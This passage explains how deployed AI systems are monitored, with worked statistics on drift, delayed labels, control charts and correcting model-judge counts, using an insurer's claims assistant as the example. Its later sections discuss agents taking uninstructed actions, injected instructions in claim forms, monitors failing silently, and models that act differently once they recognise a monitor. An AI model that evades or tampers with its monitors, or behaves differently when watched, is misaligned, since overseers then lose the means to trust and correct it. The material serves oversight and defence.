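Suppose the insurer's baseline is 50% water damage, 30% theft and 20% storm damage, and the shares in a month of production are 40%, 30% and 30%. Water damage contributes (0.4 − 0.5) × ln(0.4/0.5), or 0.022. Theft contributes nothing, and storm damage contributes (0.3 − 0.2) × ln(0.3/0.2), or 0.041. The total is about 0.063. The usual alarm level is 0.1, so the insurer would take no action.

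A chi-squared test on the same month gives a very different impression. For each band, the team squares the difference between the observed and expected counts and divides by the expected count. With 10,000 claims, this gives 1,000²/5,000 for water damage, zero for theft and 1,000²/2,000 for storm damage, a total of 700. If the mix of claims had not changed, the total would exceed 6 only about one time in twenty, so 700 is overwhelming evidence of a change.

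The two results are compatible, because the PSI measures how large a shift is and the chi-squared test measures how sure the team can be that there was one. For this shift the chi-squared figure is 0.07 times the number of claims, so with 50 claims it would be 3.5, which could easily be chance. A fixed PSI limit, by contrast, can give false alarms when the sample is small. With ten bands and 100 cases, the PSI averages roughly 0.09 even when nothing has changed, so a limit of 0.1 would give a false alarm in about a third of checks.

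Whether the shift matters depends on how well the system handles storm claims compared with other claims, which neither figure measures. If testing found errors in 1% of water claims, 2% of theft claims and 8% of storm claims, the overall error rate would rise from 2.7% under the old mix to 3.4% under the new one. If the error rate were the same for every type of claim, the shift would not change the overall rate. A drift alarm is therefore a reason to check performance, but it does not prove that performance has fallen.

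*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes two separate tests. A team would first test whether the distribution of the data has changed at all, and then whether performance has fallen by more than a margin set in advance. The paper is a position paper about medical prediction models. It contains no experiments and does not cover generative AI. It cites a review that found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had plans for surveillance after deployment.

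Like the chi-squared test, the test for a changed distribution will detect trivial differences if it has enough data. The performance test avoids this by using a margin, but a team needs the correct answers to run it. An average can hide a decline in one group of patients, so Dolin and colleagues suggest also testing whether correct and incorrect predictions have moved between groups.

They also warn that a measure of distance between two distributions can serve as a test only once the team knows how large it would be by chance. To find out, the team can pool the baseline and production cases, shuffle them into two random groups of the original sizes, and calculate the distance between the groups. It repeats this about a thousand times and counts how often the shuffled groups differ by at least as much as the real ones. This works for the PSI and for more elaborate measures, although tests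 on data with many variables need larger samples to detect the same change.

### Estimating performance without labels

The insurer's figure of 3.4% is an estimate of the current error rate based only on the old error rates and the new mix of claims. It needed no new labels (the correct answers for individual cases). Statisticians call this method importance weighting, and it relies on P(Y|X) staying the same. If this month's storms caused a kind of damage that the model handles badly, and it got 20% of storm claims wrong instead of 8%, the true error rate would be 7%.

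Leest and colleagues measured what happens when that assumption fails. They estimated the F1 score of a model that predicts which subscribers will leave. The score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the model misses cases or raises false alarms. When they simulated a real drop in listening, the importance weighting estimate was off by 0.01 on average, compared with 0.12 for assuming that nothing had changed. They then simulated a pipeline fault by setting the activity records of a random half of users to zero. This time importance weighting was off by 0.16, compared with 0.09 for assuming no change, because it treated users with missing records as users who had stopped listening. Another method, which treats every shift as a recording fault, had an error of 0.05 on the pipeline fault and 0.41 on the real drop in listening.

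Their own method combines the two approaches. It reproduces each known pipeline fault on old labelled data, reweights those data to match the current population, and scores the model. For faults that left data missing, this reduced the average error in estimating the subscriber model's F1 score from 11.2 to 6.8 points on a 100-point scale. The remaining error is still large, even though the conditions were favourable, because the faults were simulated and the researchers assumed that the team had identified them.

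The method looks more useful for deciding what to repair. In a twelve-week example, labels arrived 37 days late and several faults occurred at once. In week 6, a failed join between two tables affected a large share of users, but repairing it would have helped little. A change in the payment codes did more harm. In week 8, however, the estimate missed a sharp fall in performance that occurred as the share of subscribers who left nearly doubled.

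*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) detects failures by measuring disagreement between a model's answers and plausible alternatives. The method trains the model's last layer to produce a range of plausible predictions for each case. On baseline data, it draws many alternative sets of predictions and records the largest share of cases on which any set disagrees with the model's own answers. It repeats this to establish a normal range. In production, it measures disagreement in the same way on unlabelled cases and raises an alarm if the result is unusually high. The reasoning is that plausible alternatives agree on familiar cases but diverge on cases where the model is unreliable.

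With the false-alarm rate set at 10%, they tried the method on three datasets where performance was known to fall:

| Dataset | Detected with 10 cases | With 20 cases | With 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records from different hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| Photographs from a newly collected test set | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Tissue images from different hospitals | 89% | 93% | 99% |

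The heart disease results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points at 50 cases, which Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge as a shortcoming. A method that compares only the inputs detected the heart disease shift 98% of the time with 50 cases but the photograph shift only 4% of the time, so a team cannot assume that a detector that works on one kind of data will work on another. The disagreement method did well at ignoring harmless change, raising few alarms on hospital records from 2018 onwards, where a model for predicting deaths lost little or no accuracy. A team could reasonably use such a method to decide when to pay for labels, but the absence of an alarm would not show that the system still works.

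### When the correct answers arrive late

When labels are delayed, the first to arrive also tend to be misleading. A customer who notices an obvious underpayment may complain within days, but a dispute over the meaning of a clause can take months. Leest and colleagues had a similar problem with loan data. Recent loans appeared in their data only if they had already ended, which made the newest loans an unrepresentative group. The researchers therefore sampled only from the first 24 months of the evaluation period.

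The remedy is to group cases by decision date and compare groups of the same age. For example, 10,000 baseline decisions might eventually lead to 50 confirmed errors, 15 of which were found within 30 days. If a new month's 10,000 decisions have led to 24 confirmed errors after 30 days, that is 60% more than the baseline at the same age, even though it is below the baseline's final total of 50. The new month will end with about 80 errors if they continue to surface at the usual pace.

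A team can also use an early outcome in place of a late one. Dolin and colleagues mention hospital readmission within 30 days as a substitute for readmission within 90. These substitutes can become less reliable, so the team should keep checking them against the final outcomes. Some outcomes also depend on how people act on the prediction. If a model flags a patient as likely to return to hospital and staff respond with extra care, the patient may stay well, and the prediction will look wrong in the record.

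The most dependable way to detect that a system has stopped working as intended is to pay experts to check a random sample of cases promptly, for example each week. This gives the team an unbiased estimate of the error rate, including the effects of concept drift. Complaints and appeals provide labels at no extra cost, but they are not a random sample because they come only from people who noticed a problem and had the time to pursue it.

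Small samples give noisy estimates. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the noise by adding labels from a second model and correcting for that model's mistakes. Suppose the second model labels 5,000 cases that people haven't checked, and the system's error rate is 5% by those labels. On another 200 cases that people have checked, the error rate is 4% by the second model's labels and 6% by the true labels. The second model understates the error rate by two points, so the corrected estimate is 7%. This estimate is right on average however poor the second model is, but a poor model does little to reduce the noise.

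In the experiments, the monitor received one true label and 15 unlabelled cases at each step. Gradually adding noise to the images pushed an image classifier's average error over the permitted limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with about step 800 for true labels alone. A method without any true labels raised no alarm during the test. When a small language model was given harder questions, its error crossed the limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, and true labels alone did so at about step 530. Using a stronger labelling model, GPT-4.1, brought the combined method's alarm forward to about step 450. The second model's labels shortened the delay, but most of it remained because one true label per step is very little evidence.

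### Control charts and the cost of a quick alarm

Once labels arrive regularly, a team can plot the error rate on a control chart, which shows a metric over time with limits around its baseline. Suppose a system gets 4% of cases wrong in the baseline, and staff label 400 cases a day. The standard error of the daily rate, which measures how much it varies by chance, is √(0.04 × 0.96 / 400), or 0.98 percentage points. The usual upper limit is three standard errors above the baseline, or 4 + 2.94 = 6.94%, so the team investigates any day with 28 or more errors.

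If the true error rate rises to 6%, the system makes 50% more errors, but an average day has only 24, which is within the limit. The chart shows the rise on 23% of days. The team will wait four to five days on average for an alarm, and about one time in six it will still have had none after a week.

Lowering the limit from three standard errors to two shortens the average wait to about two days, because the chart then gives an alarm at 24 errors and catches the rise on 53% of days. But the team also gets more false alarms, about one a month instead of about one every 300 days. The better choice depends on how much work an investigation takes and how much harm the extra errors do.

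A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart detects small, lasting changes sooner because it adds up deviations over many days. Each day the team takes the error rate, subtracts the baseline and a small allowance, and adds the result to a running total that cannot fall below zero. The team investigates when the total passes a limit. If the true error rate rises from 4% to 5%, the allowance is half a percentage point and the limit is 5 points, the total grows by half a point a day on average and reaches the limit after about ten days. The three-sigma chart would take about three weeks to detect the same change.

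Both charts assume that cases are independent. If one storm produces 200 similar claims and the model makes the same mistake on many of them, the daily rate will vary much more than the formula predicts. The team should then set its limits from the variation it has seen between normal days, or count the storm as one event.

Even a test with a low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms when it is run repeatedly or on many metrics. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run once a day for 30 days, has a 79% chance of giving at least one. A team that runs such a test daily on 20 metrics gets one false alarm a day on average. For large sets of metrics, Dolin and colleagues point to methods that limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of alarms that are false.

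Zhang and colleagues limit the probability that the monitor ever gives a false alarm, however often the team checks it. In most of their experiments, that limit was 25% for the whole run. The limit delays alarms, and so does their metric, the average error since release. If the error jumped from 4% to 8% after 300 days, the average would take another 100 days to reach 5%, even if the team knew every correct answer. An organisation that used the method for long periods would need to restart the calculation regularly, and each restart would bring a new chance of a false alarm.

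### How often to check

Checking more often helps only if each check includes enough cases. If the team in the control chart example combines five days of labels into a weekly check, it has 2,000 cases and the three-sigma limit falls to 5.3%. The weekly check then has a 90% chance of catching a rise in the error rate to 6%, compared with a 72% chance that at least one of five daily checks catches it. But if the error rate jumps to 12%, the daily chart will almost certainly catch it on the first day, while the weekly check may not catch it for most of a week. It makes sense to run both, with the daily chart for sudden failures and the weekly one for gradual decline.

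How often a team needs to check a system depends on how much harm the organisation will accept before a problem is stopped. At 400 cases a day, a rise in the error rate from 4% to 6% means eight extra wrong decisions a day. An organisation that will accept no more than 40 extra errors has five days to detect the problem, find someone to investigate and stop it. If the investigation usually takes three days, at most two are left for detection, so a weekly check is too slow.

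When outcome labels take 37 days to arrive, as in the subscriber example, the latest performance figure describes the system as it was more than a month ago, however often the team recalculates it. The team can still check inputs, data pipelines and fixed test cases every day. Many faults begin with a release or a change of settings, so the team should also mark the dates of those events on its charts to help people connect later changes with their causes.

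### Epic's sepsis model and the wrong baseline

A drift monitor compares production with a baseline, so it doesn't help if the baseline was wrong. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records, released a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), a study of 38,455 hospitalisations, found an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often gave false alarms.

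Epic disputed the findings, partly over the ground truth. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but objects that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers imprecise and not very meaningful clinically. Results also differed between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside studies.

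These studies found a gap between the supplier's figures and the hospitals' own, which is different from a decline over time. A hospital that took its first month of use as the baseline could have seen steady performance for years while the model missed most cases. The hospital needed to test the model on its own patients, using a definition of sepsis that its doctors accepted, before looking for drift.

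Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. Each system had adjusted the new model to its own past data and kept the old one running silently, so the researchers could compare both on the same patients. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 and the old one's from 0.65 to 0.84.

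The new version still needed local baselines. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to set the alarm at a score of 14 and another at 37. At those settings, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Wong and colleagues recommend that each institution validate the model locally and suppress repeat alerts.

### Three faults behind Claude's worse answers in 2025

Post-mortems, which engineers write after a failure, show how a large AI service can stop working as intended. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains why Claude models gave some users worse answers in August and September 2025. Three overlapping faults in the software and settings that serve the models caused the problem.

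The first fault was in routing. From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model went to servers that Anthropic had configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load between servers sent more requests to the wrong servers, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, the company's coding tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Some were affected much more, because the system tended to send a user's later messages to the same server. The share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google Cloud's Vertex AI. Anthropic released a fix on 4 September.

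On 25 August, Anthropic introduced a faulty setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. A model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token, a word or part of a word, based on the probability it assigns to each option. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to out-of-place tokens, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious error. The setting affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change. The post-mortem does not give the share of requests affected.

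The remaining fault lay in the compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the TPUs. In December 2024 engineers noticed that the system sometimes dropped the most probable token, and added a workaround. In late August 2025 they rewrote that part of the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem. But the workaround had also been hiding a separate bug in a fast method for finding the most probable tokens. That method sometimes returned completely wrong results, and this could depend on how many requests the chip was handling at once. Anthropic confirmed the effect on Haiku 3.5 and thought that Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 might also have been affected. It does not report what share of requests this fault affected, either.

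Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, made spot checks and tried changes on small groups before a full release. These checks did not show the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations where problems had occurred. The symptoms also differed between platforms, so the reports seemed to have no common cause. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change in load balancing.

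An average can hide a fault of this kind. Suppose 10% of normal requests fail, as do 30% of those misrouted to the wrong servers. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall failure rate rises by only 0.16 percentage points. An evaluation with 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 0.95 points, so it could not detect the rise. If the team had separately graded just 100 misrouted requests, the 20-point gap would have been clear. A monitor on users' inputs would have missed the fault because the inputs had not changed.

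Anthropic said it would develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on its production systems. An evaluation run on a correctly configured test server cannot detect that the router is sending customers' requests to a different server.

### Three product changes in 2026

The following spring, users of Claude Code again reported worse results. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces the problem to three changes in the product around the model. The changes did not affect customers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API.

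On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium because long pauses made the program appear frozen. Its tests had shown only a slight loss of quality, but users disliked the change, and Anthropic restored the higher setting on 7 April. On 26 March, it released a change that was supposed to clear old reasoning once from any session left idle for more than an hour. A bug cleared reasoning again at every later turn, so Claude lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices. The bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder for staff to reproduce. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April.

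On 16 April, after several weeks of testing had found no loss of quality, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited the length of Claude's answers. After complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for two models. They withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

A drop of that size is easy to miss. If a model's success rate falls from 70% to 67% and a team runs 500 tasks with each version of the prompt, the standard error of the difference is 2.9 points, about as large as the drop. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the team would need nearly 4,000 tasks with each version, or a more efficient design that compares the two versions task by task. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to gradually release any change that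 might reduce quality. It also wants more of its staff to use the same version of the product that its customers use.

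## Checking how generative models and agents behave in use

Error rates and control charts depend on someone marking each case right or wrong. The insurer can do that for a payment amount, but its assistant also writes letters and looks up documents, and these tasks rarely have a single right answer. Two refusal letters can differ in every sentence and both be acceptable, while a third that closely resembles one of them is unacceptable because it leaves out the right to appeal. Comparing drafts with a standard letter therefore would not separate good from bad. The insurer has to write down what a letter must and must not contain, and then a person or another model has to check the letters against those criteria.

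A generative model also usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same claim can lead to a good letter on one run and a bad one on the next. A team that sends fixed test inputs through the system every day can therefore miss a fault if it runs each input only once. If a test claim produces a bad letter once in 100 runs, the insurer would need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one.

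Agents are even harder to check because they act as well as write. An assistant can write a faultless letter even though it opened six files it had no reason to open. When something visibly goes wrong, the cause may be many steps earlier. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026), which compares software for agents with conventional operating systems, gives the example of an out-of-date memory record at step 3 that causes a failure at step 18. It also points out that nobody has settled what to observe. A single call to the model is too small a unit, examining a full run takes a lot of resources, and reliably measuring how runs vary would take more repeats than production provides.

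### One claim through the monitoring chain

A monitoring chain for an agent can have six stages: a trace of each case, automatic rules, classifiers, a model judge, human review of a sample, and escalation. The early stages need few enough resources to cover every case, and the later ones examine fewer cases in more depth.

Suppose a customer claims for a ceiling damaged by a leak from the flat above. The assistant looks up her policy and that of her upstairs neighbour, who is also a customer, and finds that his has lapsed. The draft letter offers her the right amount, but adds that the insurer cannot recover the cost from the neighbour because he has no cover. This discloses one customer's information to another. The insurer's filter would not catch the disclosure because it was built to remove names and policy numbers, and the sentence contains neither.

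The trace records what the system did on one case, in order. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes traces, which cover every model call, tool call and change of state, from metrics, such as average cost or success rate, and from logs, structured records of events for debugging and audit. For the leak claim, the trace should contain the versions of the model and prompt, both look-ups and their results, the draft, the filter's changes, the handler's approval and the payment, all under one claim number. The tools should write these entries themselves, because the model's own description of its work is another output that needs checking.

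Ordinary software traces leave out much of this. *Towards an Agent Operating System* notes that the usual trace formats do not show what a piece of reasoning was based on or how old a retrieved record was. *Agent System Operations* (2026) describes the metrics, logs and traces of existing agent systems as often unreliable or incomplete. It suggests adding signals closer to the failure, such as the model's uncertainty about each token, which an organisation can obtain if it runs its own model. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, lists more than a dozen monitoring products that cover generative AI. A bought tool can record both look-ups, but the insurer still has to define which look-ups are improper and decide who may read the traces, since they are full of customers' personal data.

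Automatic rules can run on every step, but they cover only what somebody thought of in advance. One rule might allow the assistant to open only the policy named in the claim, so looking up the neighbour would break it. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) recommends automatic alerts for unusual sequences of tool calls, repeated failed steps, and reasoning that departs from the expected pattern. It also matters where a rule runs. *AI Runtime Infrastructure* (2026) observes that tools for tracing and logging collect data for later inspection and do not affect the run. If the insurer builds its rule into the look-up tool, the tool blocks access to the neighbour's file and the sentence never reaches the draft. If the rule scans the traces overnight, the letter may already have been posted by the time the problem is found.

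A classifier is a model, usually small, that sorts text into categories. The insurer could train one to score each letter for information about third parties and another for pressure on the claimant. Classifiers cope with varied wording better than rules do, but they give a score, so the insurer has to choose a cut-off. In its guidance on responding to incidents in AI systems, Microsoft suggests watching for shifts in classifiers' confidence, anomalies in outputs and sudden increases in user reports. A shift in confidence may mean that the letters have become worse, or only that they now contain a kind of text that is new to the classifier.

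A model judge reads the trace and answers written questions about it, such as whether the assistant needed every document it opened and whether the letter reveals anything about a person other than the claimant. The answers depend on the circumstances of the claim, which a rule or a small classifier cannot take into account. The judge costs more to run, and it both misses problems and raises false alarms. It should be a different model from the one that wrote the letter, because there is evidence that agents built on the same model tend to fail together.

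Human reviewers then read the letters the judge flagged and a random sample of those it passed. They look for individual problems in the flagged letters and use the random sample to estimate how much the earlier stages miss. Shuffling the two groups together and hiding the judge's verdict helps, because a reviewer who knows a letter has passed will probably read it less carefully.

The last stage is escalation. The reviewer who finds the sentence about the neighbour needs to know whom to tell and how urgently. Microsoft recommends basing severity on the field of use, the people affected and the nature of the content, as well as the number of records. One lapsed policy would rank very low if severity depended only on the number of records. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* suggests linking each user complaint to the trace of the case, so that investigators can see what the agent did.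 It also recommends correcting agents during a task where possible, because this is faster and less risky than releasing a new version. At the insurer, the handler could reject the draft and tell the assistant to leave the neighbour out.

A chain like this can produce more alerts than anyone can follow up. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) proposes sorting them with failure mode and effects analysis. The insurer used the same method to fill its monitoring register, but the paper applies it to monitoring output as it arrives. The researchers tested this on an early-stage agent system with known faults in how its parts fitted together, using realistic bundles of documents in which they had planted errors. They report no production data, so the test is weak evidence about alerts from unknown faults. They assume that such integration faults, rather than the limits of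 the model, cause most failures in deployed systems. Anthropic's post-mortems are consistent with that assumption, since all six causes lay in the software, settings and prompts around the models.

### Correcting a judge's count

Suppose the insurer's judge reads all 10,000 letters in a month and flags 250, or 2.5%. That figure differs from the share of letters that are bad, because the judge misses some bad letters and flags some good ones. The judge's sensitivity is the share of bad letters it flags, say 0.90. Its specificity is the share of good letters it passes, say 0.98.

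If r is the true share of bad letters, the share that the judge flags is

p = sensitivity × r + (1 − specificity) × (1 − r)

The first term is the bad letters it catches and the second is the good letters it flags by mistake. Solving for r gives

r = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for model judges. For the insurer, r = (0.025 − 0.02) / 0.88, or about 0.57%, so the flag rate of 2.5% overstated the problem more than fourfold.

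| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad letters | 51 | 6 | 57 |
| Good letters | 199 | 9,744 | 9,943 |
| Total | 250 | 9,750 | 10,000 |

Only 51 of the 250 flags, about one in five, are real. The judge is fairly accurate, but it wrongly flags 2% of good letters, and good letters are so common that these false alarms far outnumber the bad letters it catches. If 10% of letters were bad, the same judge would raise 1,080 flags, and 900 would be real. A team that does not expect so many false alarms may conclude from the first few dozen that the judge is broken and stop reading its flags.

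The correction is only as reliable as the two accuracy figures it uses. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates them from a calibration set of cases with known answers. It also adds a confidence interval and a method for choosing which cases to label to make that interval as short as possible. Specificity matters most when failures are rare. Suppose the insurer had people check 1,000 good letters and the judge wrongly flagged 20 of them. The true specificity could plausibly be between 97.1% and 98.9%. At the lower figure the corrected rate is below zero, which is impossible, and at the upper figure it is about 1.5%. The insurer would therefore know only that between 0 and 150 of the month's letters were bad. To estimate specificity to within 0.2 percentage points, it would need to check nearly 19,000 good letters.

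The formula also fails if the judge is little better than chance. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the condition that the judge must flag bad cases more often than good ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the result becomes unstable well before the judge fails this condition, because a small denominator magnifies every error in the numerator. An error of one point in the flag rate moves the answer by 1.1 points when the denominator is 0.88, and by 5.6 points when it is 0.18.

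An alternative that *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* examines, called PPI++, starts from the human labels instead. It is a refinement of the method that adds a second model's labels to a small checked sample:

estimate = human rate in the checked sample + λ × (judge's rate in production − judge's rate in the checked sample)

The weight λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human ones. If reviewers check 1,000 random letters, they might find eight bad ones, or 0.8%, while the judge flags 2.8% of the same letters and 2.5% of all letters. The checked sample seems to contain slightly more suspicious letters than the full set, so the estimate should be slightly lower than 0.8%. For a judge this accurate and failures this rare, the best λ is about 0.2, and the estimate is 0.8 + 0.2 × (2.5 − 2.8), or 0.74%. The judge reduces the variance of the estimate by only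 about a sixth, because most of its flags are false. But a poor judge harms the estimate less here than in the Rogan–Gladen formula, because λ falls towards zero and the estimate stays close to the human rate.

### What studies of model judges have found

Judges differ widely in accuracy, and a judge that does well on one task may be of little use on another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether items from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, it recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs (a sensitivity of 0.871) and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones (a specificity of 0.968). The researchers then ran it on 65,704 pairs and applied the Rogan–Gladen correction. To estimate the uncertainty, they resampled the papers and the judge's accuracy figures 10,000 times, recalculating the results each time.

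Those figures were good enough for the study because similar pairs were common, making up 43% of the calibration set. The same accuracy would not help measure the insurer's bad letters. A judge that wrongly flags 3.2% of good letters would flag more than 2.5% of letters even in a month with no bad ones, so the formula would give a negative rate. The specificity figure is also uncertain because it is based on only three mistakes in 94, and the true value could be anywhere from about 91% to 99%.

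The correction also assumes that the judge is equally accurate across the whole set of cases, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* acknowledges. In production, that assumption can fail without warning, for example when a storm brings unfamiliar kinds of claims or the supplier updates the judge. If the insurer replaces the assistant's model but keeps the judge, it would have to check that the judge is just as accurate on the new model's letters before reusing the old calibration.

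*Catching One in Five* (2026) is closer to the insurer's situation and much less encouraging. It examined a model judge on production agents that carry out transactions over several turns of conversation. The judge's recall (sensitivity) was about 0.2 when measured by patterns of failure, and it flagged nothing in the study's main batch.

If the insurer's judge caught only 20% of bad letters and still had a specificity of 0.98, a flag rate of 2.5% would mean a true rate of 0.005 / 0.18, or 2.8%, instead of 0.57%. The dashboard would show the same flag rate in both cases. The study presents its own estimate, that true failure rates could be three to six times the reported ones, as an illustration, because missing four patterns in five does not necessarily mean missing four bad turns in five. One overlooked pattern might account for most of the bad turns or hardly any.

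The paper concludes more firmly that no correction is possible when the judge flags nothing in a batch, because the result is zero both when the system doesn't have a kind of failure and when the judge cannot detect it. Only independent data, in practice from people, can distinguish the two cases. An insurer whose judge returns a row of zeros should therefore have people read some of the letters.

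### What a clean sample allows

An organisation that reads n letters at random and finds no bad ones can say with 95% confidence that the rate of bad letters is no higher than about 3/n. This is known as the rule of three. It holds because, if the true rate is r, the chance that n random letters contain no bad ones is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. After 300 clean letters, the rate could still be 1%, which is 100 letters a month at the insurer. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take 30,000 clean letters, or every letter for three months.

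The rule assumes that the sample is random and that reviewers recognise every bad letter in it. If they recognise only 90%, the limit rises to 3/(0.9n). Clean samples from successive months can be combined only while the system stays the same. Ten clean months of 300 letters each would lower the limit to 0.1%, but updating the model in the eleventh month would restart the count.

Sampling is more efficient when combined with the judge. Suppose reviewers read all 250 flagged letters and confirm that 51 are bad, which also identifies customers to whom the insurer may owe an apology. They no longer need to know the judge's specificity, because they have removed the false alarms by hand. They only need to estimate how many bad letters are among the 9,750 that passed. They read 300 of these at random and find no bad ones, so at most about 1%, or 98 letters, are bad. The month's total is therefore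 between 51 and about 149, or 0.5% to 1.5%. Reading the 550 letters takes about 92 hours at ten minutes each, and the insurer learns more than it would have by calibrating the judge on 1,000 good letters.

Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the letters that passed. Only six of them are bad in the example, but the insurer cannot tell six from 98 by sampling 300. It could read more of these letters, or sample more heavily from claims where a miss would do the most harm and weight the results to account for this. For a failure that must almost never happen, such as a payment to the wrong account, a rule that checks every payment works much better than sampling.

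Rao and colleagues list the balance between automated and human-validated monitoring among the open questions from their workshops. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that companies testing the most advanced agents now rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain their models in tests, because of the volume of data. If each of the insurer's 10,000 monthly claims took 20 steps and a person needed a minute for each step, reading them all would take more than 3,300 hours a month. Reading a few hundred random cases is still practical at almost any scale, and without doing so nobody knows what the automated monitors miss.

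### The October 2026 key practices

In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten key practices for dealing with agents that do things nobody asked them to do. The practices fall into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The two practices in the detection stage are to monitor for unexpected activity and to validate and secure the monitors.

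The events to detect are control incidents and near-misses. In a control incident, an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's controls, security measures, or explicit or implicit policies, even if nobody outside the organisation is affected. A near-miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. For example, if the insurer's assistant tried, without instruction, to pay a claim that no handler had approved, and the payment tool blocked the payment, that would be a near-miss. An insurer that logged only completed payments would have no record of it.

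Actions that result from an attacker's hidden instructions do not count as control incidents, because somebody instructed them. The distinction affects the remedy. If hidden text in a claim form caused a payment, the insurer needs to screen forms better, but if nobody instructed the payment, the agent itself may be at fault. Monitoring the payment alone cannot show which happened, so the insurer also needs the trace, including the full text of the claim form.

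Behaviour can also be called "unexpected" only if someone has written down what to expect. Several of the agencies' preparation practices help with this. They advise giving agents instructions that clearly state the scope of the task and its limits, restricting access to what the task requires, and sending any necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway, with a strict list of permitted destinations where possible. Each limit makes monitoring easier, because any attempt to cross it is unexpected by definition. An organisation that follows the AI RMF can also use the statement of scope to fill a gap in MAP, which has no explicit item for expected behaviour. The agencies also recommend agreeing on indicators and severity scores beforehand, opening a channel for reports from affected outsiders, and building a means of stopping the agent quickly.

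The practice on validating monitors addresses the problem seen with the judge that flagged nothing, which is that a monitor may raise no alerts because it is broken. The insurer already plants fictitious customer details to test its filter. It could test the rest of the chain in the same way, by adding cases with an improper look-up or a threatening sentence and counting how many reach a human reviewer. It should also check daily that traces are arriving from each component. Securing the monitors means, at least, that the assistant has no permission to change its own traces, rules or thresholds, and that somebody outside the team that builds it approves any change to them.

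CyberScoop reports that the guidance cautions against relying solely on AI to monitor and restrain models under test, but the passage it quotes does not contain that caution. The passage recommends that both people and AI systems test the control measures before use, and that AI systems take part only where a stray action could not harm critical systems. The broader caution may still be sensible. Cybersecurity and AI experts told CyberScoop that a combination of human oversight, technical controls and AI systems works best.

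The agencies wrote the practices for training and evaluation, and say only that they may also apply to deployers. In its press release, the NSA (2026) goes further and "strongly" encourages all organisations that use such systems to adopt them. It also notes that control incidents can occur in deployment as well as in testing. The insurer's assistant works on short tasks, and a handler approves every letter, so most of the document's concerns about containment barely apply to it. The two detection practices cost little and suit it well, and they would matter more if the insurer let the assistant settle small claims without a handler.

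### When a model recognises that someone is watching

As Rao and colleagues note, researchers have found models that can detect an evaluation, so good results in testing may not carry over to use. Monitoring has the same limitation if a model acts differently when it recognises a monitor, because a clean record is then evidence only of how the model behaves while monitored.

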